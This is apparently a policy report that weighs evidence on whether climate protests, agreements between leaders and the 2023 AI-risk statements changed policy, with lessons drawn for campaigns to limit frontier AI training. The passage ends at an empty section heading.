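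Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections* reported an estimate by Fabel's team that the strikes account for about 7 percent of the Greens' gains between 2019 and 2021. In the 2021 federal election, the Greens rose from 8.9 to 14.8 percent of the vote. If the 7 percent share applied to that election, the strikes added about 0.4 percentage points, or around three seats in parliament. The coalition that the Greens then joined had 47 seats more than it needed.

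This may well be too low, because comparing counties can only reveal effects that differ between them, and a strike in Berlin appeared on television everywhere. If the strikes moved every county by two points, the comparison would miss it. Nobody has found a good way to measure the nationwide effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened in Germany without the strikes.

*From Streets to Ballots* (Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha, 2024) applied the rainfall method to the European Parliament elections of May 2019. Green parties did better where strike day had been drier, but so did the radical right, and its gain was more than twice as large. The paper suggests that the strikes annoyed some voters and inspired others. The size of the radical right's gain could also mean that dry regions differed from wet ones in some other way, which would make rainfall a less reliable way to measure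 the strikes' effect.

### What legislators said

British members of parliament talked far more about climate change once the strikes began. In 2017 and 2018, together they posted about six climate tweets a day and raised the subject once a day in the House of Commons. In 2019 they posted about 34 climate tweets a day and raised the subject three to four times a day.

Local strikes explain little of this. Researchers matched the tweets and speeches of 553 MPs to the dates and places of strikes, comparing each MP with their own usual behavior. A strike in the constituency led to about one extra climate tweet for every nine MPs, and the effect was strongest on the day of the strike. Strikes had no detectable effect on speeches in the Commons, even after the researchers allowed for MPs often being away from Westminster on Fridays. A speech demands more of an MP than a tweet because it uses up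 scarce time in front of colleagues and party managers.

Hussain and colleagues found that MPs spoke more about climate change if their constituencies had more protests. But they compared yearly totals and warned that they could not rule out other causes. MPs for environmentally minded places probably see more protests and talk more about the climate, so the study that compared each MP with their own habits is more convincing.

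In Germany, Green members of the federal parliament were more than twice as likely as those of other parties to respond to local protests on Twitter. The strikes therefore drew the most responses from politicians who needed the least persuading, though this may have helped voters see which party shared their concern.

In May 2019, a week after Thunberg spoke at Parliament, the House of Commons approved a Labour motion declaring a climate emergency. Labour's leader introduced the motion by pointing to the surge in activism, but it was not binding. The following month, on the recommendation of its official climate advisers, Britain wrote into law a binding target of net zero emissions by 2050. Ministers had asked for that advice in October 2018, before the strikes had spread to Britain.

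### What became law

Climate Emergency Fund's review cites a study by Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule, which found that environmental protests between 1961 and 1990 led to more hearings in Congress but had little effect on the final policy. Jon Agnone's study of 1960 to 1998 found that each additional protest reported in *The New York Times* made a new federal environmental law 1.2 percent more likely, and that protest had the most effect when public opinion was already favorable. The review also cites Erik Johnson and colleagues, who found that the American environmental movement had the most influence when it combined protest with conventional lobbying. That supports using both approaches, although both were probably also more common in years when Congress was friendly.

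Emissions are a tougher test. Olzak and Soule, with John Muñoz, compared American states between 1990 and 2007 and found that carbon dioxide emissions fell where environmental protest increased, while the number of environmental lobbying groups made no significant difference. The study controlled for the environmental policies each state adopted, so the result doesn't show that protest worked by changing the law. In Italy, *Climate Activism Favors Pro-environmental Consumption* (Marini and Nocito, 2025) found that people in areas with climate strikes bought fewer second-hand cars, and cleaner ones. AI campaigners can't rely on similar changes in consumer behavior, since people who give up a chatbot do little to stop a company from training the next one.

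*The Impacts of Climate Activism* (Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies, mostly from the United States and Western Europe. It found strong evidence that activism shifts opinion and media coverage, moderate evidence that it changes votes and what politicians say, and only suggestive evidence that it affects policy or emissions.

On September 20, 2019, while hundreds of thousands of people marched in Germany's climate strikes, Angela Merkel's government announced a climate package with a carbon price of 10 euros a tonne from 2021. The strikers called it feeble. In December the Greens, who shared power in many German states, used their position in the upper house to raise the price to 25 euros. The protests had made the weak measure embarrassing, but it took a party with votes in the upper house to raise the price.

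The next improvement came through the courts. Young people, including a leader of the German strikes, had sued over the government's climate law, and in 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that it left too much of the burden to later generations. Within weeks the government raised its 2030 target from a 55 percent cut in emissions to 65 percent. The court based its decision on the constitution, not the size of the protests, but the politicians who responded so quickly were facing an election that September.

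### What governments pledged

The best case that the strikes changed an international commitment is the European Union's 2030 emissions target, which had been a cut of at least 40 percent from 1990 levels. In the elections of May 2019, the Greens' group in the European Parliament grew from about 50 seats to 74, and the two largest groups lost their joint majority. Ursula von der Leyen, the nominee for Commission president, needed votes from several parties that July. She promised a cut of at least 50 percent, with a plan to reach 55, and won by nine votes. In December 2020 the member governments agreed on a net cut of at least 55 percent, which became law in 2021.

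The 55 percent target was not new, however. The Dutch government had been asking for it since 2017, and the European Parliament had backed it in October 2018. Thunberg had asked for 80 percent. The Paris Agreement also required countries to submit new or updated pledges by 2020, so the EU would have reviewed its target anyway. Poorer, coal-dependent members accepted the deal partly because EU funds would help pay for it. Most likely, the strikes opened a policy window for a proposal that officials already had, and it won sooner and by a wider margin than it otherwise would have.

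The strikes achieved much less at the UN. At a summit in New York three days after the September strike, dozens of countries promised net zero emissions by 2050, but the largest emitters offered little. When the annual climate conference met in Madrid that December, Thunberg attended and a huge crowd marched through the city. The talks ran almost two days late, but governments still failed to agree on rules for trading emission cuts, and the final text only urged countries to be more ambitious.

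The pandemic delayed the next conference, in Glasgow, until November 2021. This time governments finished the trading rules, asked one another to strengthen their 2030 targets within a year and agreed to "phase down" coal power, the first mention of coal in a conference decision. In the final minutes, India, with China's support, had insisted on "phase down" instead of "phase out". Shortly before the conference, the UN Environment Programme calculated that the latest pledges would cut projected 2030 emissions by 7.5 percent, while limiting warming to 2 degrees required a 30 percent cut. Few countries strengthened their targets in the following year.

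UN climate conferences work by consensus, so a country without a strong climate movement can hold back the rest. Climate strikes were largest in Western democracies, whose governments were already the most willing to act. China, the largest emitter, pledged in 2020 to become carbon neutral before 2060 without a comparable movement at home, and the American pledge of 2021 depended on Joe Biden's election. A campaign for limits on AI would have the same problem if it grew only in countries that would have agreed to them anyway.

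### Campaigners inside the talks

Thousands of campaigners attend UN climate conferences as observers, and some advise governments directly. In the early 1990s, lawyers from a London charity helped small island states organize as a negotiating group. In 1994 these states proposed the first draft of a protocol, under which rich countries would cut their emissions by 20 percent by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set their target at about 5 percent by 2012.

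Two political scientists, Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell, developed a way to judge such efforts by asking whether campaigners deliberately gave negotiators information, and whether the negotiators then behaved differently than they otherwise would have. This is a stricter test than CeSIA's count of citations in official documents. By this standard, environmental groups had moderate influence at Kyoto, where they affected the debate and the positions of some governments but got little of what they wanted into the text. Campaigners had much more influence on the 1994 UN convention on desertification, where the industries and ministries with something to lose were weaker.

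Katharina Rietig, who has observed the climate talks and interviewed participants, finds that campaigners do best when they start early, while ministries are still deciding what their delegates will say. By the time a conference opens, most delegates have instructions they can't change. If she is right, a march outside the hall comes too late to affect that year's deal, though it may affect the next set of instructions.

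### After the strikes

The pandemic halted the mass marches in March 2020, and they never fully recovered. Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants* reported 2,000 to 3,000 people at a strike before Germany's February 2025 election, compared with about 20,000 before the 2021 election.

German politics had changed too. Once in government, the Greens had to impose costs, and in 2023 they pushed a law to replace oil and gas boilers with heat pumps. An economist told DW's *Why are young German voters abandoning the Greens?* that many households saw the pumps as an investment they could not afford, and opposition was fierce. The Greens' share of the German vote in European elections fell from 20.5 percent in 2019 to 11.9 percent in 2024. By the 2025 election campaign, according to Space Daily, mainstream parties were wary of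 mentioning the climate, while the far-right Alternative for Germany campaigned against wind turbines.

Opponents of climate policy also protested. In early 2024 farmers blocked roads with tractors in much of Europe, and within weeks the European Commission had withdrawn a proposal to halve pesticide use and begun to loosen environmental conditions on farm subsidies. The farmers had an easier task, because they wanted to stop rules rather than write them. The EU kept its 55 percent target, and in November 2025 its ministers agreed on a 90 percent emissions cut by 2040, but let countries meet up to five percentage points of it by paying for cuts abroad.

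Governments also made protest riskier, largely in response to groups that blocked roads. British laws of 2022 and 2023 let the police restrict noisy marches, made it a crime to lock oneself to an object in order to cause disruption, and let courts ban individuals from protesting. Police in Bavaria held some activists for weeks to prevent blockades. Clean Energy Wire reported that German conservatives wanted harsher sentences, but most experts who testified to a parliamentary committee thought existing law was enough.

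Campaigners at the UN climate talks also had less room, because the 2022, 2023 and 2024 conferences were in Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, which all suppress protest. Yet governments first called for a transition away from fossil fuels at the 2023 conference in Dubai, where demonstrators could do little outside the UN's own zone. At the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, tens of thousands of people marched and more than 80 countries wanted a plan to carry out that transition. Oil producers objected, and the main decision did not mention fossil fuels.

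## Do agreements made by leaders survive without public support?

How long a deal between leaders lasts could depend on how many people support it, whether anyone organizes to defend it, or its legal form. A popular deal may still lack organized defenders or a binding legal form. People who prefer public mobilization often say that a deal made quietly between leaders will not outlast them because it lacks public support. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI seems to support this, since Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office. But leaders have also abandoned agreements that most voters wanted to keep.

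### How long agreements usually last

Legal form is the easiest factor to study. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), the legal scholar Nyarko followed 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012, using the State Department's list of treaties and agreements in force. He used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments. The method can include agreements that were still in force when the data ended in 2012, so one that began in 2010 counts as having lasted at least two years.

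Nyarko found that treaties approved by the Senate lasted significantly longer than comparable agreements based on ordinary legislation, even after accounting for other differences between them. In a working paper, Nyarko attributed this to the political effort needed to win two-thirds of the Senate, which only a committed president will make. In the published article, Nyarko accepts that the data cannot distinguish this explanation from others. Presidents may also send the Senate mainly agreements that both parties already support. The vote would then reflect durable support rather than create it, and making an unpopular AI deal a treaty would do little to help it last.

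Most American agreements deal with routine matters that don't decide elections, so the average is weak evidence about a deal that one party has promised to withdraw from. The data also end before the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement.

Governments seldom leave international organizations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) used news reports and other records to identify 387 withdrawals worldwide between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. It counted only exits from formal organizations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Governments carried out only about one in ten of their threats to leave, and about half of those that left came back.

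Countries were more likely to leave an international organization when their preferences had drifted away from those of other members, or when their power was declining. Nationalist and populist governments were not systematically more likely to leave. These results count against the idea that agreements between governments are generally fragile, but they don't directly test whether agreements survive without public support, because the researchers did not measure how popular each organization was.

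Averages are also less reassuring for AI, because most organizations can lose a member and carry on, but a cap on AI training would be nearly worthless without the United States or China. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that an organization is more likely to die after a founding member leaves.

### The Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear program and admit more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. Nobody signed the document, which the Obama administration treated as a political commitment that needed no Senate vote. Congress passed a law giving itself time to review the deal, but to block it, opponents had to pass a resolution against it and then override Obama's veto. He therefore needed the support of 34 senators instead of the 67 that a treaty requires. He got 42, all Democrats or independents who sat with them,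 which was enough to keep the resolution from reaching a final vote.

The Iran nuclear deal had organized support. Twenty-nine American scientists, including veterans of the nuclear weapons program, endorsed it in an open letter, as did retired generals and admirals. Peace groups lobbied undecided Democrats. Opponents spent far more on advertising and still lost. But the campaign in favor had won over only one party, and Trump was already promising to get rid of the deal.

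Polls on the Iran nuclear deal disagreed widely. The Pew Research Center found that approval fell from 33 percent in July 2015 to 21 percent in September, when 49 percent disapproved. Jewish Journal's *Tracking Public Opinion on Iran* (2015) lists a Washington Post/ABC poll from the same month with 51 percent in favor and 41 percent against. The Post's question described what each side would do, while Pew asked whether people approved of an agreement many of them barely knew, which probably explains most of the gap.

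By May 2018, when Trump was about to decide whether to withdraw, the deal looked safer. CNN (2018) reported that 63 percent of 1,015 adults opposed withdrawal and 29 percent favored it. In the same poll, 62 percent thought Iran had broken the terms, although international inspectors had certified that it was complying. So at least a quarter of respondents believed Iran was cheating and still wanted to stay in.

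That majority was soft. Axios' *Most Americans don't know enough about the Iran nuclear deal* (2018) reported a CBS poll that let people say they didn't know enough to judge. Fifty-seven percent chose that answer, 21 percent favored staying in the deal and 21 percent favored leaving. The Pew Research Center found that a quarter of the public had heard nothing about the deal. Iran Times (2018) compared that month's polls and found margins from 34 points in favor of the deal to 8 points against, depending largely on the wording.

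People who learned more about the deal did tend to want to keep it. In a December 2016 survey, the University of Maryland had respondents read the incoming administration's arguments against the deal and arguments for staying in it, and two-thirds then opposed withdrawing. But very few voters get a briefing like that before an election.

Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018. Under American law, sanctions stayed suspended only if the president kept renewing waivers, so he could bring them back by not renewing. The deal had no notice period, and his approval rating hardly moved that month. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for about a year and then began to exceed them.

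### Paris, twice

The Paris Agreement was better known and more popular. In late 2015, a New York Times/CBS poll found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted the United States to join a binding agreement to limit emissions. When Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, a Washington Post/ABC poll found that 59 percent opposed the decision and 28 percent supported it, though about two-thirds of Republicans were in favor. After he ordered the second withdrawal in January 2025, more Americans again disapproved than approved, according to polls reviewed by Just Security.

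Announcing an exit can also weaken opposition to it. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) describes an experiment by the political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate. Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, they showed Americans expert forecasts that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, that it would stay, or that the outcome was uncertain. People who read that it would probably leave became less supportive of the agreement. When the researchers questioned some of the same people again after the real announcement, support among Republicans had fallen 9.3 points.

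The second result has no comparison group, so other news in those weeks could have contributed, but it is consistent with the experiment. Beliefs about climate change itself hardly moved. A poll taken while a president is still in an agreement overstates the resistance he will meet from his own side when he leaves, which is a problem for AI campaigners.

After President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, organized supporters of the agreement responded. Governors, mayors and hundreds of companies promised to keep cutting emissions, and some states passed stronger climate laws. These supporters could protect policies within their own power, but they could not keep the country in the agreement.

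The Paris Agreement's exit rules made more difference to U.S. membership than its popularity did. No country could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and leaving took another year after that. The withdrawal Trump announced in 2017 took effect only on November 4, 2020, the day after he lost the election, and the United States was out for just 107 days before it rejoined under Biden. By 2025 the three-year wait had passed, so leaving took one year. But the rules preserved only formal membership. Trump had said in 2017 that the government would immediately stop carrying out the country's pledge.

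### A treaty that outlived its defeat

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) in June 1979. It would have capped each side at 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, and later at 2,250, with lower limits on those that carried several warheads. In polls that year, large majorities of Americans favored limiting nuclear weapons by agreement with Moscow, but fewer supported the treaty itself once they heard the arguments. In one poll, only 23 percent could name the two countries in the talks. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never held one.

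Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the SALT II treaty as "fatally flawed," but in May 1982 he said that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he chose to retire an older missile submarine so that a new one would fit under the treaty's limits. He abandoned the limits in 1986, citing Soviet violations, and that November the Air Force exceeded them by equipping one more B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. By then the two governments had largely observed the unratified treaty for more than seven years, longer than it was meant to last.

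The nuclear freeze movement was near its height when Reagan made his 1982 promise and may have influenced it, but the military reasons for the promise were probably enough on their own. The Soviet Union had missile factories running and could have added weapons faster than the United States. The treaty also set a limit of ten warheads on the largest Soviet missile, which could have carried many more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told the Senate in 1979 that the treaty was a modest but useful step. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite and could respond to a violation by exceeding the limits itself.

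SALT II was also easy to keep. Both countries added thousands of warheads without breaking it, and because the treaty never took legal effect, the Soviet Union didn't have to scrap the roughly 250 launchers it had above the lower cap. A limit that forced AI companies to forgo their next generation of models would be much harder to keep.

### Why a majority was not enough

The three cases look different again beside the NATO alliance, which Trump threatened to leave in 2018 and did not.

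| Agreement | Legal form | Americans overall | The president's own party | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal | Political commitment | 63% against leaving in 2018 | 51% of Republicans for leaving | Left after less than three years |
| Paris Agreement | Joined by the president alone | 59% against leaving in 2017 | About two-thirds of Republicans for leaving | Left twice |
| SALT II | Signed, no Senate vote | For arms limits, less sure of the treaty | Republican platform against it | Largely observed until 1986 |
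| NATO | Treaty with Senate approval | 74% for keeping or raising the US commitment in 2025 | About six in ten Republicans saw US alliances as beneficial | Still a member after the 2018 threat |

Trump withdrew from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement even though majorities of Americans wanted to stay in both. NATO was different because many of his own supporters and many Republican senators valued the alliance. European governments had also sped up their defense spending, which gave him something to show for his threat to leave.

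A president can lose fewer votes by leaving an agreement than by staying in it, even when most voters oppose leaving. Suppose that in a hypothetical electorate of 100 voters, 63 oppose leaving, but 45 of them would never vote for him. He can lose only the other 18, and if one in twenty of those cares enough to switch, he loses about one vote by leaving. Suppose also that 25 of his supporters want to leave, and one in twenty would desert him for breaking his promise to do so. He would then lose slightly more than one vote by staying.

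If a campaign made one in five of the 18 care that much, leaving would lose him between three and four votes, and he would do better to stay. The same campaign among the 45 would change nothing until his party lost an election. And if followers adopt their leader's position, as Republicans apparently did over the Paris Agreement, there will be fewer than 18 as soon as he announces his decision.

Leaving an international organization may even help a president politically. Just before the 2020 election, researchers showed Americans pairs of invented presidential candidates. Republicans were about 5 percent more supportive of candidates who wanted to leave flawed international organizations, while Democrats were 6 to 10 percent less supportive. A Republican president who leaves one can therefore please his own party while angering mostly people who already oppose him.

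Officials may sometimes protect agreements that voters have never heard of. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the list included only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations to which the United States belongs. They suggest, without direct evidence, that the State Department and other agencies may have pushed back because they valued having a formal voice. If so, support inside the government can preserve obscure commitments, though it did not save the Iran deal, which Trump had campaigned on leaving.

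### Exit terms for a limit on AI

An AI agreement would need rules for how it ends as well as how it starts, because a cap that made sense one year might be pointless or harmful a few years later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes terms for a limit on the computing power used to train a single system. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, while some states outside the agreement keep a lesser ability to build advanced AI.

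Under his plan, the agreement would run for five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap, such as progress against rogue AI and catastrophic misuse, and the members would have to accept them. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

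Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which an outside country obtains enough chips to train a system at the limit and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to respond by then. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. If no outside country could catch up, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

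The four-month notice period protects members against a rival but gives up the main benefit of the Paris rules, which delayed departure until voters had chosen another president. A waiting period can also give countries time to bargain. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail, but he withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended, after other members agreed to better rates. Four months might be enough for two leaders who want a deal to negotiate one, but it is very little time for Congress to pass a law or for campaigners to organize even one state.

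A five-year term raises a different problem. American presidents serve four years, so any five-year agreement would span at least one inauguration. If leaders signed in June 2027, the president elected in 2028 could withdraw from the agreement with four months' notice, and whoever held office in June 2032 would decide on the extension during a presidential campaign.

The initial ten-year term of New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, was due to end in February 2021, sixteen days after Biden took office. He and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty with two days left. Talks under Trump had failed, so it would probably have lapsed if it had been due to expire a month earlier. The treaty allowed only one extension, and Finke notes that it has now expired.

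Finke's extension rule also ends the restrictions if members fail to agree, so a single major power could end the agreement by refusing to cooperate. Drafters could instead keep the cap in place until members agree to change it, but governments would be warier of signing. Finke suggests a compromise that requires consent only from a chosen group of members. He also warns that companies expecting the limits to end would use the last months to prepare a rapid restart, and that lobbyists would focus on the renewal date. Campaigners could organize around the same date, but they would start with less money.

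Legal wording can do little to stop a government that has decided to leave a treaty. The ABM Treaty allowed withdrawal only if extraordinary events had jeopardized a country's "supreme interests," but the United States judged for itself that this condition was met when it left in 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons, although many governments still don't recognize its departure. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 without formally leaving.

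Finke thinks a treaty without a withdrawal clause could work, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships and did not let members leave early. But Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended two years later.

In the scenario that Finke analyzes, members have no technical means of stopping one another, so they comply mainly because breaking the agreement would damage their reputations. Just Security's review warns that a country with a habit of leaving agreements will find it harder to rejoin them and to win concessions in new ones. But most of that damage comes later, often under another government, while the leader who withdrew can win approval immediately. The Iran and Paris withdrawals suggest that concern for reputation abroad will not keep a president in an agreement that the president's own voters want to leave.

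The restraint that sustained SALT II was more immediate, because each side could see what the other was doing and respond in kind. Finke hopes for something similar in AI. He cites proposals for members to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that each could halt the others' training runs by withholding its key. Such a system would give even a leader who cared nothing about reputation a reason not to leave suddenly. Nobody has built one at the scale a treaty would need.

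Domestic defenders would also be harder to find for an AI agreement than they were for NATO. Unlike the chemical companies under the Montreal Protocol, companies under an AI cap would gain from its end and could privately tell a new president so. The likeliest defenders are security officials who value being able to inspect a rival's data centers and legislators in both parties who have publicly committed to the limit. Campaigners would have to recruit them before the first change of president, since four months' notice would leave almost no time afterward.

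## What did the 2023 statements on AI risk achieve?

AI researchers published two open statements in the spring of 2023. That autumn, Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and the United States and Britain each set up an institute to test AI models. People close to events have said that a statement mattered for some of these steps, but the only evidence that the statements influenced the others is that the steps came afterward.

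### A demand and a sentence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first statement, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The statement asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

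More than 1,000 people initially signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Some early names were fake, which the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) attributes to a leak before publication. Musk had incorporated a new AI company that same month, so critics could easily question his motives. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures, but no lab paused.

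The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second statement on May 30. It was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested keeping it to one sentence so that more people could agree with it. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), professors from Chinese universities also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

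The March letter was aimed first at companies, with governments as a fallback, while the May statement had a wider audience. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Australia's ABC in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are," but that only governments can set global priorities. The center also wanted experts to see how many of their colleagues shared their worry, which might make it easier to speak up.

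A leader who endorsed the March letter would have had to explain how to stop private companies, how to check on China and what would happen after the six-month pause. Endorsing the May sentence required none of this, because a summit, a speech or a new research body could each count as treating the risk as a priority. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the sentence on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this," as STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported.

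Company leaders could also sign the sentence because it did not commit them to anything. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that regulation was "essential" but was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. The lobbying broke no promise, because he had not made one in May 2023.

### The road to Bletchley

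| Date in 2023 | Step | Evidence that a statement contributed |
|---|---|---|
| April 17 | Members of the European Parliament call for a global AI summit | Written: they endorse the main point of the March letter |
| April 24 | Britain announces a £100 million AI taskforce | None |
| May 24 | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies | Two people say he asked about the May statement, which was not yet public |
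| June 7 | Sunak announces a summit | His public reply to the May statement, and a European legislator's opinion about the March letter |
| June 18 | Britain puts Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce | Hogarth had signed the March letter |
| October 30 | Biden signs his executive order | Timing only |
| November 1–2 | Bletchley summit; Britain and the United States launch institutes | Indirect for Britain, timing only for the United States |

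The best-documented effect of the March letter was a request for a global summit on AI. Members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the AI Act asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to convene one. According to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation*, they found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its "core message" that powerful AI needed more political attention. They were already writing a law, though, and the letter gave them an occasion to ask for help. Neither Biden nor von der Leyen convened the summit they wanted.

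Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, believed that the March letter also changed minds in London. In ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), he said that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the letter appeared, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel." He was observing Britain from Brussels, and he was also criticizing it for talking about danger without regulating.

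TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) contains the strongest testimony that the May statement had influence. Two people with knowledge of Sunak's meeting with Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he surprised his guests by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the meeting took place on May 24, six days before the center published the statement. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), released that day, mentions a discussion of "existential threats" but no statement. The center had been collecting signatures privately, so Sunak may have seen the text early, or the two sources may have confused this meeting with a later conversation. If he did see it early, the statement influenced him before the public knew about it.

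Sunak was hearing the same warning in other ways. Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). When the three company heads met him that May, they argued for Britain to lead an international summit (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global AI summit in London. Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the company heads well, helped to design the taskforce in spring 2023 and later led the summit negotiations.

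Sunak also had political reasons to choose this subject. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that the prime minister focused on existential risk to avoid duplicating the G7's work. Britain's AI industry was smaller than America's and its market was smaller than the EU's, but AI safety was a field it could still lead. Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic after leaving office, and the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* calls him the "driving force" behind the summit.

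ChatGPT, which had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, was the largest other cause of concern about AI that year, and without it neither statement would have received so much attention. The May statement can't have caused the public's alarm, because its own press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans already thought AI threatened humanity's future. But ChatGPT doesn't fully explain Britain's response, since every government knew about it and only Britain's built its diplomacy around the danger of losing control of AI. Britain was fairly likely to hold an AI summit in late 2023 without either statement, but less likely to hold one about catastrophe. The May statement probably helped by letting Sunak say in public what his advisers and the companies were telling him in private.

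Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on November 1. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but did not mention extinction and set no limits. The governments also agreed to hold further summits and to commission a regular scientific report.

### The American order

Biden's order required companies to tell the government about training runs larger than any known at the time and to share the results of their safety tests. It also covered bias, jobs, privacy and the use of AI to make biological weapons. The signatories of both statements would have welcomed the reporting rule, and the March letter had asked governments to track large amounts of computing power. But no official has publicly credited either statement, and much of the work had begun earlier. The White House published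 a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies on May 4, before the extinction statement.

Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, gave the Associated Press a different account of what had worried the president. Biden had seen fake images of himself, heard cloned voices, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which the villain is a rogue AI. Reed said the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about.

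Lobbying was also under way in Washington. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes a network of effective altruists who were advising the White House, Congress and think tanks on AI with money from technology billionaires. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The article is hostile and probably exaggerates the network's power, but the network could have gotten a reporting rule into an order without any public statement.

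The American institute also seems to have had separate origins. Harris announced it on the first day of the summit, which annoyed some in London, but a British official told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that Washington had shared the plan months earlier.

Most of the well-known signatories of the May statement worked in the United States, but Britain's prime minister adopted its language far more readily than Biden did. This suggests that a statement's effect depends heavily on whether a leader already has a use for it.

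### What lasted

The reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks. The French organizers left the companies' follow-up off the program and hung banners promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction," according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. China signed the final text, but the United States and Britain refused. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports speculation that the Americans objected to language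 on diversity and inclusion. The British government said that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal with the harder questions of national security, a subject Britain had raised at Bletchley.

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that same week and said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a mission to help industry as well as test models. Both institutes kept testing models. Their staff had made themselves useful to security officials, and the British institute had started with £100 million, about ten times the American institute's budget.

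The British institute always had limited power over companies. In 2023 officials asked for full access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and the companies refused. TIME reports that officials privately admitted the request was a mistake and decided that staying on good terms with the companies was more important. By early 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, but it rarely published its findings or said whether the companies had acted on them.

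The scientific report has been the most lasting result. A panel of about 100 experts, chaired by Bengio and with advisers from 30 countries, published the first full edition in January 2025 and a second a year later. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits the panel with building a shared scientific understanding of AI risks. The panel may be the start of an epistemic community like the one behind the ozone treaty, though the ozone community had members inside government.

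### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

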